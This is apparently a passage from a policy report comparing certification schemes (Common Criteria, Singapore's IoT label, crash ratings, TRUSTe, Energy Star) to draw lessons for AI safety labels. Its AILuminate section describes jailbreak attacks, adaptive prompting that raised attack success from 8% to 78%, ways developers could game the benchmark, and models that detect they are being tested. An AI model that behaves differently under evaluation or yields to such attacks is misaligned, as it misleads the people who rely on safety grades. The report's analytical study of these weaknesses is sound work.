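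In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread around the world through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. This did not make the certificate false, because the evaluation had not considered attacks by hostile strangers on the internet. A buyer could have learned this from the security target, but not from the "EAL4" rating alone.

GAO reports that vendors could also narrow their claims during the evaluation, by removing a security feature after the laboratory found a flaw in it. They only had to fix the flaws in the features that remained. This undermines the sorting that Spence described, because the vendor of a weak product could avoid failing this way. The laboratory's full report stayed confidential, so removing a feature did little harm to the vendor's reputation.

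GAO mainly criticized the scheme because nobody knew whether it worked. NIAP had not collected data on the flaws that evaluations found or the fixes that followed, and said that nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors made this data difficult to collect. The available estimates are hard to reconcile. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly all products, which led to two or three fixes on average. Shostack summed up Schaffer's case for the scheme as $100,000 for a 30% chance of finding a flaw and a 40% chance of adding a security feature.

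Some evidence also supports the scheme. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluations had improved how they develop products, and one of them expected the improvements to carry over to its other products. Jackson quotes Smith, a security specialist, who said that such schemes produce more secure products and that vendors should ask whether they get "the most bang for the buck". Even Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University, a critic of the scheme, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that it was sound and had some benefit but was not cost-effective. The testing laboratory atsec (2006) replied to GAO that vendors and laboratories could deal with the problems GAO had raised, though atsec's business is evaluations.

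The objection is fair when applied to the headline level, but less so when applied to the whole evaluation, which produced two or three worthwhile fixes per product. Buyers couldn't tell from the label how much protection they were getting, and a mark for AI red-teaming could easily have the same flaw. A developer could pay for a very deep test of whether its chatbot refuses requests in English for one kind of weapon, then advertise the test's depth without mentioning its narrow scope.

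### Protection profiles and the European successor

The United States responded by no longer letting vendors write their own claims. NIAP now requires products to conform to a protection profile that it has approved for that type of product, with matching tests. Two certified firewalls have therefore been tested against the same requirements, and a vendor can't quietly drop a requirement that its product fails.

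The international agreement moved in the same direction. According to the testing company Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products*, certificates now qualify for mutual recognition only up to EAL2, unless the product follows a protection profile that member countries developed together. Governments gave up some depth in exchange for comparability. But Windows 2000 had also met a protection profile, so the change helps only if the people who write a profile choose a realistic attacker.

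A profile for AI customer-service agents, for instance, could specify which harms the tests cover, what access the attackers have and which tools the agent may use, so that certificates for competing agents would be comparable. This profile would be harder to write than one for firewalls because developers and researchers do not yet agree on a complete list of attacks.

Europe, by contrast, kept the depth scale but simplified what the buyer sees. The EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme on Common Criteria (EUCC) started on February 27, 2025, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*, and the French cybersecurity agency issued the first two certificates about six weeks later. One was for a Thales smart card used in devices that record lorry drivers' hours. Smart cards suit the method because they are small, change slowly and have well-understood attackers.

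EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how thoroughly evaluators searched for and tested vulnerabilities, so buyers can use the level to judge the testing as well as the documentation. atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate* describes a "substantial" certificate for a program that erases files. atsec's certifiers assessed the program at EAL2, with the second of five grades of vulnerability analysis.

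EUCC has replaced the EU's older national schemes, which have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*. The change affects a large part of the world market. Digital Watch's *European Commission launches EU cybersecurity certification scheme for ICT products* reports that Europe has half of all Common Criteria laboratories and issues more than 60% of the roughly 350 certificates granted each year.

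EUCC is still voluntary, so EU institutions are trying to give vendors a reason to pay for it by linking the certificate to legal duties. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has invited companies to join pilot evaluations that connect EUCC with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Viou (2026), in *EUCC*, describes a January 2026 proposal for a second Cybersecurity Act, which would speed up certification and use it to simplify compliance with other rules. A certificate that replaces paperwork a vendor would otherwise have to complete is worth money to that vendor even if no customer asks for it.

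### Singapore's four levels

Common Criteria is far too expensive for a $60 camera. Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme grades the depth of assessment for ordinary shoppers, with one to four asterisks on the product. It covers connected household devices such as routers, cameras, door locks and lights. The requirements below come from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025).

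| Level | What the manufacturer must meet | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No universal default passwords, a way to handle reports of vulnerabilities, and software updates | Reviews the manufacturer's declaration and evidence |
| 2 | All mandatory requirements of the European standard for consumer devices, ETSI EN 303 645 | Reviews the declaration and evidence |
| 3 | The same, plus eight requirements for secure development and maintenance | Also scans the software for common errors, known vulnerabilities and malware |
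| 4 | The same as Level 3 | Also attacks the device |

For levels 1 and 2, the laboratory reads documents and screenshots, much as UL Solutions does for its AI mark, and the agency then reviews the laboratory's assessment. A shopper who sees two asterisks may well assume that somebody tried to hack the device, but these levels require no laboratory testing.

At Level 3, the software scan takes about three to five working days, including the report. The manufacturer must fix exploitable vulnerabilities or justify an exception, and the laboratory scans the software again afterward. If the scan finds many known vulnerabilities, the agency urges the manufacturer to withdraw the application and repair the product first. The agency says a Level 3 device would probably resist unskilled attackers who use ready-made tools.

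Level 4 adds penetration testing, in which the laboratory attacks the device without inside knowledge of its design. The work should take no more than 15 working days. The laboratory must run a minimum set of tests for that type of device and spend at least four days on attacks it designs itself. The device passes if the testers find no critical or significant vulnerabilities. The agency claims only that a pass shows resistance to a basic attacker and to well-known, straightforward attacks.

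An AI label could most usefully copy the four days of free testing. They set a minimum amount of effort that a developer can't avoid by training on the published tests. The agency also uses the findings to update the minimum tests, so an attack that one laboratory invents can become a compulsory test for all later products. The 15 working days would also fit between two releases of an AI model, while a Common Criteria evaluation would not. Four days would be short for a frontier model, but the number is easy to change.

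The label expires after three years. For Level 4, the manufacturer gives the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore a sample of the device, which the agency can use to investigate if someone later reports a vulnerability. If a product turns out not to meet its declared requirements, the agency can ask the manufacturer to fix it, or can review or remove the label.

### Who applies for Singapore's label, and why

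By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned the label, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026), a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* product list had 516 entries at about the same time. The list is probably shorter mainly because the agency moves expired labels to an archive.

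The list shows each product's level but gives no totals for the four levels. Its ten newest entries that February were all Wi-Fi routers, nine at Level 2 and one at Level 1, so none had needed a laboratory test. Ten routers from two brands are not a fair sample of 516 products, but they show manufacturers going one level above the legal minimum and stopping below the levels that require a laboratory test.

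The label is compulsory only for routers. Every home router on sale in Singapore must reach Level 1, and the government plans to raise the minimum to Level 2 by the end of 2027. MDDI's factsheet explains that attackers use routers to get into home networks or launch attacks on others. A global operation in 2025 found more than 2,700 infected devices in Singapore, including routers. Level 2 will require better protection for passwords, stored data and communications, but manufacturers will still only have to declare that their routers meet these requirements.

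For devices other than routers, the reward is meant to come from shoppers who prefer labelled products. The number of applications suggests that manufacturers see some value in the label, but it does not show that shoppers pay more for labelled products, and it includes applications from router makers, who must have the label.

Access to foreign markets is a more definite benefit. When two countries recognise each other's labels, a manufacturer with a label from one can skip some or all of the assessment in the other. In March 2026 Japan became the fifth country to agree on mutual recognition with Singapore, after Finland, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition* (2026).

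How much a manufacturer can skip when applying for another country's label depends on the level of its Singapore label. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* explains that Germany accepts products at Level 2 and above, while South Korea requires Level 3. Finland also required Level 3, because its own label involved independent testing, but it closed that label in July 2025. Japan accepts any Singapore level as partial evidence for its entry-level label, according to IPA's *Regarding Mutual Recognition Application for Singapore CLS & JC-STAR*. A manufacturer who wants to sell in South Korea therefore has a reason to pay for a laboratory test that Singapore's rules do not require. A similar recognition agreement for AI systems could reward deeper testing even if few customers understood the levels.

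### The US Cyber Trust Mark

In March 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up a voluntary programme for connected household devices that uses a single mark without levels. A qualifying product would carry the US Cyber Trust Mark and a QR code linking to details such as how long the manufacturer promises security updates. Shoppers would find this simpler than Singapore's four levels, but a manufacturer would get no extra credit for testing beyond the minimum.

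As of early December 2026, shoppers still cannot buy a product with the mark, for reasons that have little to do with testing. The FCC had chosen UL Solutions to lead the private bodies that would run the programme. In June 2025 it paused the work because UL Solutions had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and testing sites in China, and the company stepped down that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). In April 2026 the FCC named the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit certification body, as the replacement, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). The government provides no money for the role, so the bodies that issue the labels will share the costs.

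On October 27, 2026, the FCC proposed that manufacturers renew their certification every three years, the same period as in Singapore. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that the commission is also considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children. The public can comment until December 23. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge of the rollout, hopes that the first products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*).

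## Car crash ratings and AILuminate: published grades from a common test

The US Cyber Trust Mark can reward only manufacturers who apply for it, whereas crash-test programmes can pick a car, crash it and publish the grade even if its maker objects. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has rated cars in the United States since 1995, and Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, has crash-tested them in Europe since 1997. AILuminate, a family of tests from the engineering consortium MLCommons, applies a similar idea to AI chatbots.

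### How a car gets its grade

Car insurers and their associations fund IIHS entirely. IIHS buys most test cars from dealers, as customers would, according to its *About our tests*. PropertyCasualty360 (2017) reports that IIHS favours big sellers and usually skips expensive niche models. A manufacturer can nominate a car that IIHS had not planned to test, and then reimburses IIHS for the vehicle. IIHS's *Test Vehicle Selection* (2021) explains that if a model comes in several body styles, IIHS usually crashes the one with the most insurance policies.

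In the small-overlap test, a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour, as if the front corner had struck a tree. Engineers measure how far the structure pushed into the cabin and what forces the sensors in the dummy recorded. They also check how the dummy moved, because a near miss for a dummy could be an injury for a taller person. Technicians put greasepaint on the dummy's head and knees before the crash, and the smears show what it touched. The car then gets a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

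European governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies support Euro NCAP, which awards up to five stars. Each member organisation pays for at least one test a year, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*, and manufacturers often pay to have their own models rated. Those tests follow an auditee-pays model, and the manufacturer can normally choose the laboratory. But Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), in force since January 2026, limits what a manufacturer can gain by paying:

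- Members can nominate any unrated model on sale, so the maker of a weak car can't avoid a rating by staying away.
- Euro NCAP decides how to obtain the cars, which must be randomly selected production vehicles with the latest software.
- No make may have more than three tests in a row at the same laboratory.
- If inspectors find prototype parts, Euro NCAP repeats the test. It then takes the manufacturer's next two models from dealers or factories, at least a month after the first customers receive theirs.

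After a bad result, a carmaker can have a test repeated only if it finds the cause, changes the production line, updates the cars already sold and pays for the work. It therefore can't keep retaking the test until it passes by luck.

### Why manufacturers go beyond the law

No law requires a car to earn five stars or a good IIHS rating. IIHS says that manufacturers design for its tests because they know consumers check the ratings before buying. A grade lets shoppers compare the crash protection of two cars without understanding how either is built, so a manufacturer that pays for stronger steel can advertise its grade.

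Carmakers have changed their designs quickly after new tests. When IIHS introduced the driver-side small-overlap test in 2012, about 10% of the vehicles it tested earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. By mid-2016, thirteen manufacturers had altered the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. By 2023 nearly all vehicles tested were rated good, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). The maker of the 1997 Pontiac Trans Sport, one of the worst performers in IIHS's frontal tests, used the findings to improve a later minivan, which was rated good, according to PropertyCasualty360.

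### Evidence that better grades mean fewer deaths

A manufacturer could improve its grades without making its cars safer, so researchers have compared the grades with real crashes. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) examined IIHS's original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. Head-on crashes between two rated cars give the best comparison, because both drivers are in the same collision. The odds of death were about 74% lower for the driver of a car rated good than for the driver of one rated poor. The confidence limits ran from 28% to 91%, so the benefit was probably real but its size was very uncertain. IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real world crashes* adds that the researchers controlled for vehicle weight and the drivers' age and sex, among other factors. Drivers of cars rated acceptable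 or marginal were about 45% less likely to die than drivers of the poor-rated cars they hit.

Other comparisons in the 2005 study were weaker. In a broader set of two-car crashes between similar vehicles, the odds were 34% lower for good cars, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to IIHS, a later analysis of 14 years of crashes found a 46% benefit in head-on crashes, well below 74% but within the earlier limits.

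*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* divided driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, and adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers of cars rated good in the small-overlap test were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for cars rated marginal, though the 5% was not statistically significant.

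The 12% covers all frontal crashes, because federal databases do not identify small-overlap ones. An earlier IIHS study found that small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars rated good in the older test. If they also caused a quarter of the deaths, and the stronger structures helped in no other crashes, a 12% fall overall would mean that deaths in small-overlap crashes fell by nearly half.

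European researchers have often compared injuries within pairs of colliding cars. Suppose crashes between five-star cars and other cars injure 180 drivers in the five-star cars and 220 in the others, a ratio of 0.82. If the same ratio for two-star cars is 1.0, drivers of five-star cars have an 18% lower risk of injury than drivers of two-star cars. Researchers also adjust for weight, since the heavier car in a collision protects its occupants better.

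With this method, police and insurance data show that the risk of any injury was 10% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. The risk of serious or fatal injury was 23% lower (± 8 points) and the risk of death 68% lower (± 32). In a larger data set of 202,360 two-car crashes reported to Swedish police, the risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower and the risk of death 40% lower. The ratings seem to predict severe injuries much better than minor ones, which makes sense because the tests imitate severe crashes.

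*Real-world performance of vehicle crash test* (Segul-Gomez, Lopez-Valdes and Frampton, 2010) found no significant link between a car's Euro NCAP scores and death or severe injury in 1,259 British cases that closely resembled the tests, but the study was too small to contradict the Swedish figures. In one comparison, drivers of cars with a weaker head-protection score had 0.6 times the odds of severe injury, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 1.7. If five-star cars are 23% safer than two-star cars, two-star cars carry about 1.3 times the risk, which is inside that interval. The study is still a reason not to trust individual scores too much. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* found cars with three or four stars about 30% safer than cars with two or none, but also warned that the link may be weaker for individual models.

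### Protection that stopped at the tested side

At first, IIHS ran its small-overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. In 2016 it ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating for passenger protection. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor.

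The RAV4's structure intruded up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and its door opened. In the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar holding the door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that these two SUVs were built differently on each side. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also did substantially worse on the passenger side, probably because of differences in the thickness or type of metal that weren't visible.

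IIHS was not surprised. Its chief research officer, David Zuby, said it had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. The driver-side ratings were accurate, but a shopper who took "good" to describe the whole car would have been wrong. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

The results for these cars are strong evidence that ratings drive design. When IIHS repeated its older 40% test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, both did well. Countries that drive on the left already ran that test on the right-hand side of the car, so manufacturers who sold the same model worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. They had no such reason with the small-overlap test, which only IIHS ran.

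The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) added a passenger-side test in 2017 and required a good or acceptable rating on it for its highest 2018 award, Top Safety Pick+, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test* reports that 10 of the first 13 midsize cars tested earned a good rating. Most cars now earn a good rating on this test.

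### Why the tests get harder and ratings expire

A test that every car passes no longer helps buyers choose between cars, and gives manufacturers no reason to improve. IIHS (2025) lists several tests that it retired for this reason or replaced with harder ones. It dropped the roof-strength test in 2022, after nearly every vehicle had earned a good rating and federal rules had caught up. In the new side test, a 4,200-pound barrier hits the car at 37 miles an hour, compared with 3,300 pounds and 31 miles an hour in the old one, so the crash involves about 82% more energy.

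IIHS also raises the requirements for its awards. In 2025 it required better back-seat protection, and the number of winners fell from 71 to 48, according to Autobody News' *Tougher IIHS Criteria Slash 2025 Safety Award Winners*. IIHS tightened the rules again for 2026, but reports that 63 vehicles qualified. Kelley Blue Book's *45 Vehicles Win Top IIHS Safety Award* points out that IIHS can change its criteria more easily than the federal safety agency, which must follow a lengthy process and let the industry comment.

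Euro NCAP updates its requirements every three years, so a five-star rating from 2018 means something different from one from 2026. Its ratings last six years, according to What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?*. It is also widening the range of crashes and people it considers. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* describes new methods, including computer simulation, that account for differences between occupants and the robustness of safety systems. Manufacturers then have less to gain from tuning a seat belt to one dummy in one position.

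### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

MLCommons released the first full version of AILuminate in December 2024. The test measures how often a chatbot gives a hazardous answer when a user asks for one. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve hazard categories. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass harm such as nerve gas. Another five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy and of intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on where the chatbot is used.

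The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts, or 1,000 per category. Some imitate a naive user who asks directly, and others imitate a user who knows a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Developers can ask for a separate practice set of 12,000 prompts, and anyone can download a tenth of it. Each prompt gets one answer, so the test does not cover longer conversations.

A group of AI models judges the answers, and people check a small sample. MLCommons trained some of the judges on answers that three human raters had labelled. It keeps the judges secret because a developer could otherwise use them to filter out every answer they would mark down.

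The grade depends on how often the system breaks the rules compared with a reference system. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores. The table shows what each grade would mean if the reference broke the rules on 2% of prompts.

| Grade | Rule | Hazardous answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers | 12 or fewer |
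| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

As small open models improve, the reference should improve too, which would make every grade except Excellent harder to earn. IIHS has to design a new test to make its grades harder to earn. A grade of "Good" only means that a system is close to the reference, so a buyer also needs to know how safe the reference is.

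The judges make mistakes, mostly by marking acceptable answers as violations. Ghosh and colleagues expect this to matter less for grades because the same judges score the reference system. But the errors only partly cancel out. Suppose the reference actually breaks the rules on 1% of prompts and a careful developer's system on 0.5%, which is just enough for Very Good. If the judges also mark 1% of acceptable answers as violations, the measured rates are about 2% and 1.5%. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the careful developer's system gets Good instead of Very Good.

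### How far grades fall under attack

The standard test leaves out expert attackers. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted their attacks to a particular model would get far more hazardous answers. MLCommons therefore built a second test, the Jailbreak Benchmark, which grades each system on 1,200 ordinary hazardous prompts and then again under jailbreak attacks.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results for 39 systems. Under attack, 29 fell by one grade, six fell by two, and four kept their grade, so the average fall was slightly more than one grade. Five of the six that fell by two went from Good to Poor. No system did better than Good under attack. On MLCommons' chart, a system graded Good gives answers judged hazardous to between 7.7% and 23.1% of prompts, so every system failed on more than 7.7% of them. Readers who see only the word "Good" might not realize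 that up to 23% of answers could be hazardous.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that safety fell in all the models tested. This is consistent with four grades staying the same, because a score can fall without crossing the boundary between grades.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The ordinary prompts came from the public part of the practice set, according to MLCommons, so some developers may have trained on them. That would raise the first grade and exaggerate the drop. MLCommons also concentrated on open-weight models, and it acknowledges that the judges' error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. It did not name the systems, so customers can't credit the developers of the four that held steady. The full version was due in early 2026, but in June MLCommons still listed the v0.5 draft.

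### What a secret prompt set can prevent

Euro NCAP publishes its protocols, so carmakers know the speed and the barrier in advance, but they still have to build a car that survives the crash. Developers can train a chatbot on known prompts, so MLCommons keeps the official AILuminate prompts secret. None of the systems in the first round had been exposed to the prompts or had access to the judges, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

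The prompts are harder to keep secret after the first test, because when MLCommons tests a model that runs on its developer's servers, the prompts pass through those servers. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the test could fail. MLCommons holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. If a system then gives hazardous answers to 1% of the old prompts but 4% of the new ones, the old prompts have probably leaked.

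Reserve prompts would not reveal that a developer had trained for this type of test in general. MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool, so a chatbot tuned on the first should do almost as well on the second, even if it handles other kinds of request badly, like an SUV strengthened on only one side. The marking rules are also public. An answer giving medical, legal, financial or election advice passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct, and a developer can add disclaimers without seeing the hidden prompts.

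A fixed set of prompts also misses adaptive attacks. In a study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used a program that kept adjusting its prompts to the target system, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often did worse on another. Another problem is that some models can detect that they are being tested, even when the prompts are kept secret.

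MLCommons tries to close some of these gaps with rules. Developers may not tune a system to refuse the tested topics selectively, and any system they advertise with a grade must have the same model, instructions and safety features as the one tested. Developers who break the rules can face a public correction or a permanent ban. MLCommons relies on technical checks and developers' own declarations, which is a weaker safeguard than buying the test car from a dealer. For version 1.0, it also chose not to limit developers to a very small number of evaluations.

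### What a good grade can earn

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems tested in English. None was rated Excellent. Four were Very Good, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's small open model Gemma 2. Eight were Good, including GPT-4o, two were Fair and one was Poor. Mistral Large scored Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its answers. In similar cases, Euro NCAP counts only standard equipment in a car's main rating, but a manufacturer can get a second rating for an optional safety pack if it commits to fitting the pack to at least half the cars it sells.

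All 15 systems date from 2024, so the table can't help a customer choose between the models on sale in late 2026. By contrast, about 90% of new cars sold have a valid Euro NCAP rating. AILuminate's grades also lack the kind of evidence that supports crash ratings. Its hazard categories classify content and were not designed to estimate the risk of actual harm. No records of chatbot injuries are as thorough as police records of crashes.

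In February 2026 MLCommons announced a programme that could make the grades more useful to buyers (MLCommons, 2026). It includes a planned Risk Label, which would turn test results into a simple indicator for managers and purchasing departments, and a service offering developers practice and official tests. KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm are among the backers. Some of these companies sell systems that the label would grade, and sponsors of version 1.0 could choose to have their own systems included in the first results. IIHS's sponsors, by contrast, are insurers, who pay more in claims when a car protects people badly.

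## TRUSTe, Energy Star and the Gujarat audit experiment: how false certificates arise and can be reduced

Unlike IIHS, most certifiers get their income from fees paid by the companies they certify, so they lose a customer when they refuse an applicant. TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites, was funded this way, and untrustworthy sites became more likely to carry the seal than trustworthy ones. Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient appliances, relied on manufacturers' own figures and approved a fictitious gasoline-powered alarm clock. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat offers some of the best evidence on how to get auditors to report honestly.

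### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

Websites displayed TRUSTe's seal to reassure visitors about privacy. Microsoft put it on its privacy policy page and eBay on its registration page. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

TRUSTe's seal was easy for websites to get, and TRUSTe rarely revoked it. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports that TRUSTe at first required only that a site have a privacy policy. Later members, who paid up to $7,999 a year, had to disclose how they collected and used data, but they assessed their own practices. TRUSTe revoked two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onward required a member to change anything.

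Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly the half-million most visited, as ranked by a large US internet provider. He measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose robots visited websites and behaved like careless users. The robots typed a fresh email address into each form and counted the messages it received. They also installed every program a site offered, each on its own virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. SiteAdvisor also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

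| Group | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites. By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In these figures, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less for having the seal. A seal that is easy to get helps most when visitors would otherwise doubt a site, so those sites have the strongest reason to apply.

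TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that had forms or downloads, though the statistical evidence was weaker. He ran this check because members might have done worse in the first comparison by running complicated sites, with forms and downloads that gave the robots more to flag.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, and that an accreditation programme "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". It added that two of the four members Edelman had singled out were no longer in the programme, and that a database error had put a third member on its list. Edelman discloses in the paper that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

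The objection about privacy is partly right, because SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules barely covered. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, had a privacy policy that let it pass on email addresses, and a test registration there led to 485 emails a week. A site could do this and still qualify for the seal, but visitors who saw the seal probably expected more than an accurate privacy policy. This is the second kind of failure that Cihon and colleagues described, in which the holder meets the criteria but the criteria do not serve their purpose.

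BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local bureau. Its members look safer in the table, but the difference rests on three bad sites and is not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the published estimate suggests that members were less safe, but this is not significant either. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, who could go to TRUSTe if they disliked the wait. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

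### Why the seal lasted, and the checks that never happened

In Spence's account, a signal loses its value once experience contradicts it. TRUSTe's seal survived for years, and Edelman suggests that many visitors learned slowly or not at all. Well-behaved early members gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could exploit. Old membership lists fit this explanation. SiteAdvisor rated none of the 28 members from January 1998 untrustworthy, compared with 2.2% of the 319 members a year later and 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. These figures assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. They cover TRUSTe's whole membership, which probably explains why the 2006 figure is lower than the 5.4% for the most visited sites.

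In November 2014 the FTC announced a case against TRUSTe, which had promised to recheck its members every year but, according to the FTC (2015), skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that TRUSTe also let websites describe it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, paid $200,000 and agreed to file detailed reports on some of its practices.

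TRUSTe's payment to the FTC was less than $200 for each missed check, while a member's annual fee could be forty times that. If a proper check cost more than $200, TRUSTe saved money by skipping it, even after paying the FTC. It had skipped checks for years before the case, and ordinary visitors could not tell, because a website looks the same whether or not anyone has reviewed it. Customers of a certified AI system would have the same difficulty telling whether promised retests had been done.

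TRUSTe's successor, TrustArc, now sells an AI certificate under the TRUSTe name. According to TrustArc's *Responsible AI Certification*, its staff assess the client, report gaps and suggest how to close them. The client then receives the TRUSTe seal and a letter of attestation, and is reviewed annually. The criteria include "Safe" and "Secure and Resilient", but the listed steps don't include attacking the system to test it. Because TrustArc advises the client before certifying it, it may end up judging its own advice.

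### Energy Star and the gasoline-powered alarm clock

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Energy Star in 1992 and later ran it with the Department of Energy. Manufacturers had strong reasons to want the label. Federal agencies generally had to buy products with it or a similar designation, and in 2009 the government provided about $300 million for rebates on efficient appliances. But for most types of product, manufacturers only had to report their own energy figures.

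GAO, the congressional audit office, began testing Energy Star covertly in June 2009. Its investigators invented four manufacturers, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone, and all four became Energy Star partners within two weeks (*Energy Star Program*, 2010). The investigators then submitted 20 imaginary products with false data. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

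| Imaginary product | What happened |
|---|---|
| Gasoline-powered alarm clock, the size of a small generator | Approved without questions |
| Computer monitor | Approved within 30 minutes |
| Dehumidifier, 20% more efficient than any listed rival | Approved after the "manufacturer" confirmed the figure by email |
| Room air cleaner, pictured as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached | Approved in 11 days |
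| Ventilating fan | Rejected because the designated testing body had no record of it |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | Rejected for lack of results from an accredited laboratory |

EPA officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the clock's description. An automated system accepted the application because its energy figures were plausible. Real companies found two of the fake manufacturers on the Energy Star website and asked to buy from them, so the listing was worth money even to a firm with no products.

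Only four of the 20 products required any third-party check. Officials rejected the fan after they contacted the testing body. For the air cleaner, they asked the applicant by email whether it met UL's ozone standard and accepted a yes, although the space for UL's file number was blank. A third-party requirement therefore gave little protection unless officials confirmed the result with the third party.

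GAO's test showed that a dishonest manufacturer could get the label easily, but it didn't survey real products, so it doesn't show how many did. It also left out the checks made after products went on sale, including complaints from competitors, who sometimes tested one another's appliances. Such complaints had led the Department of Energy to order LG to remove the label from some of its refrigerators by January 20, 2010. But competitors have to buy and test a product before they can complain, and by then customers may have bought it too.

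### Laboratory tests before the label and shop purchases after it

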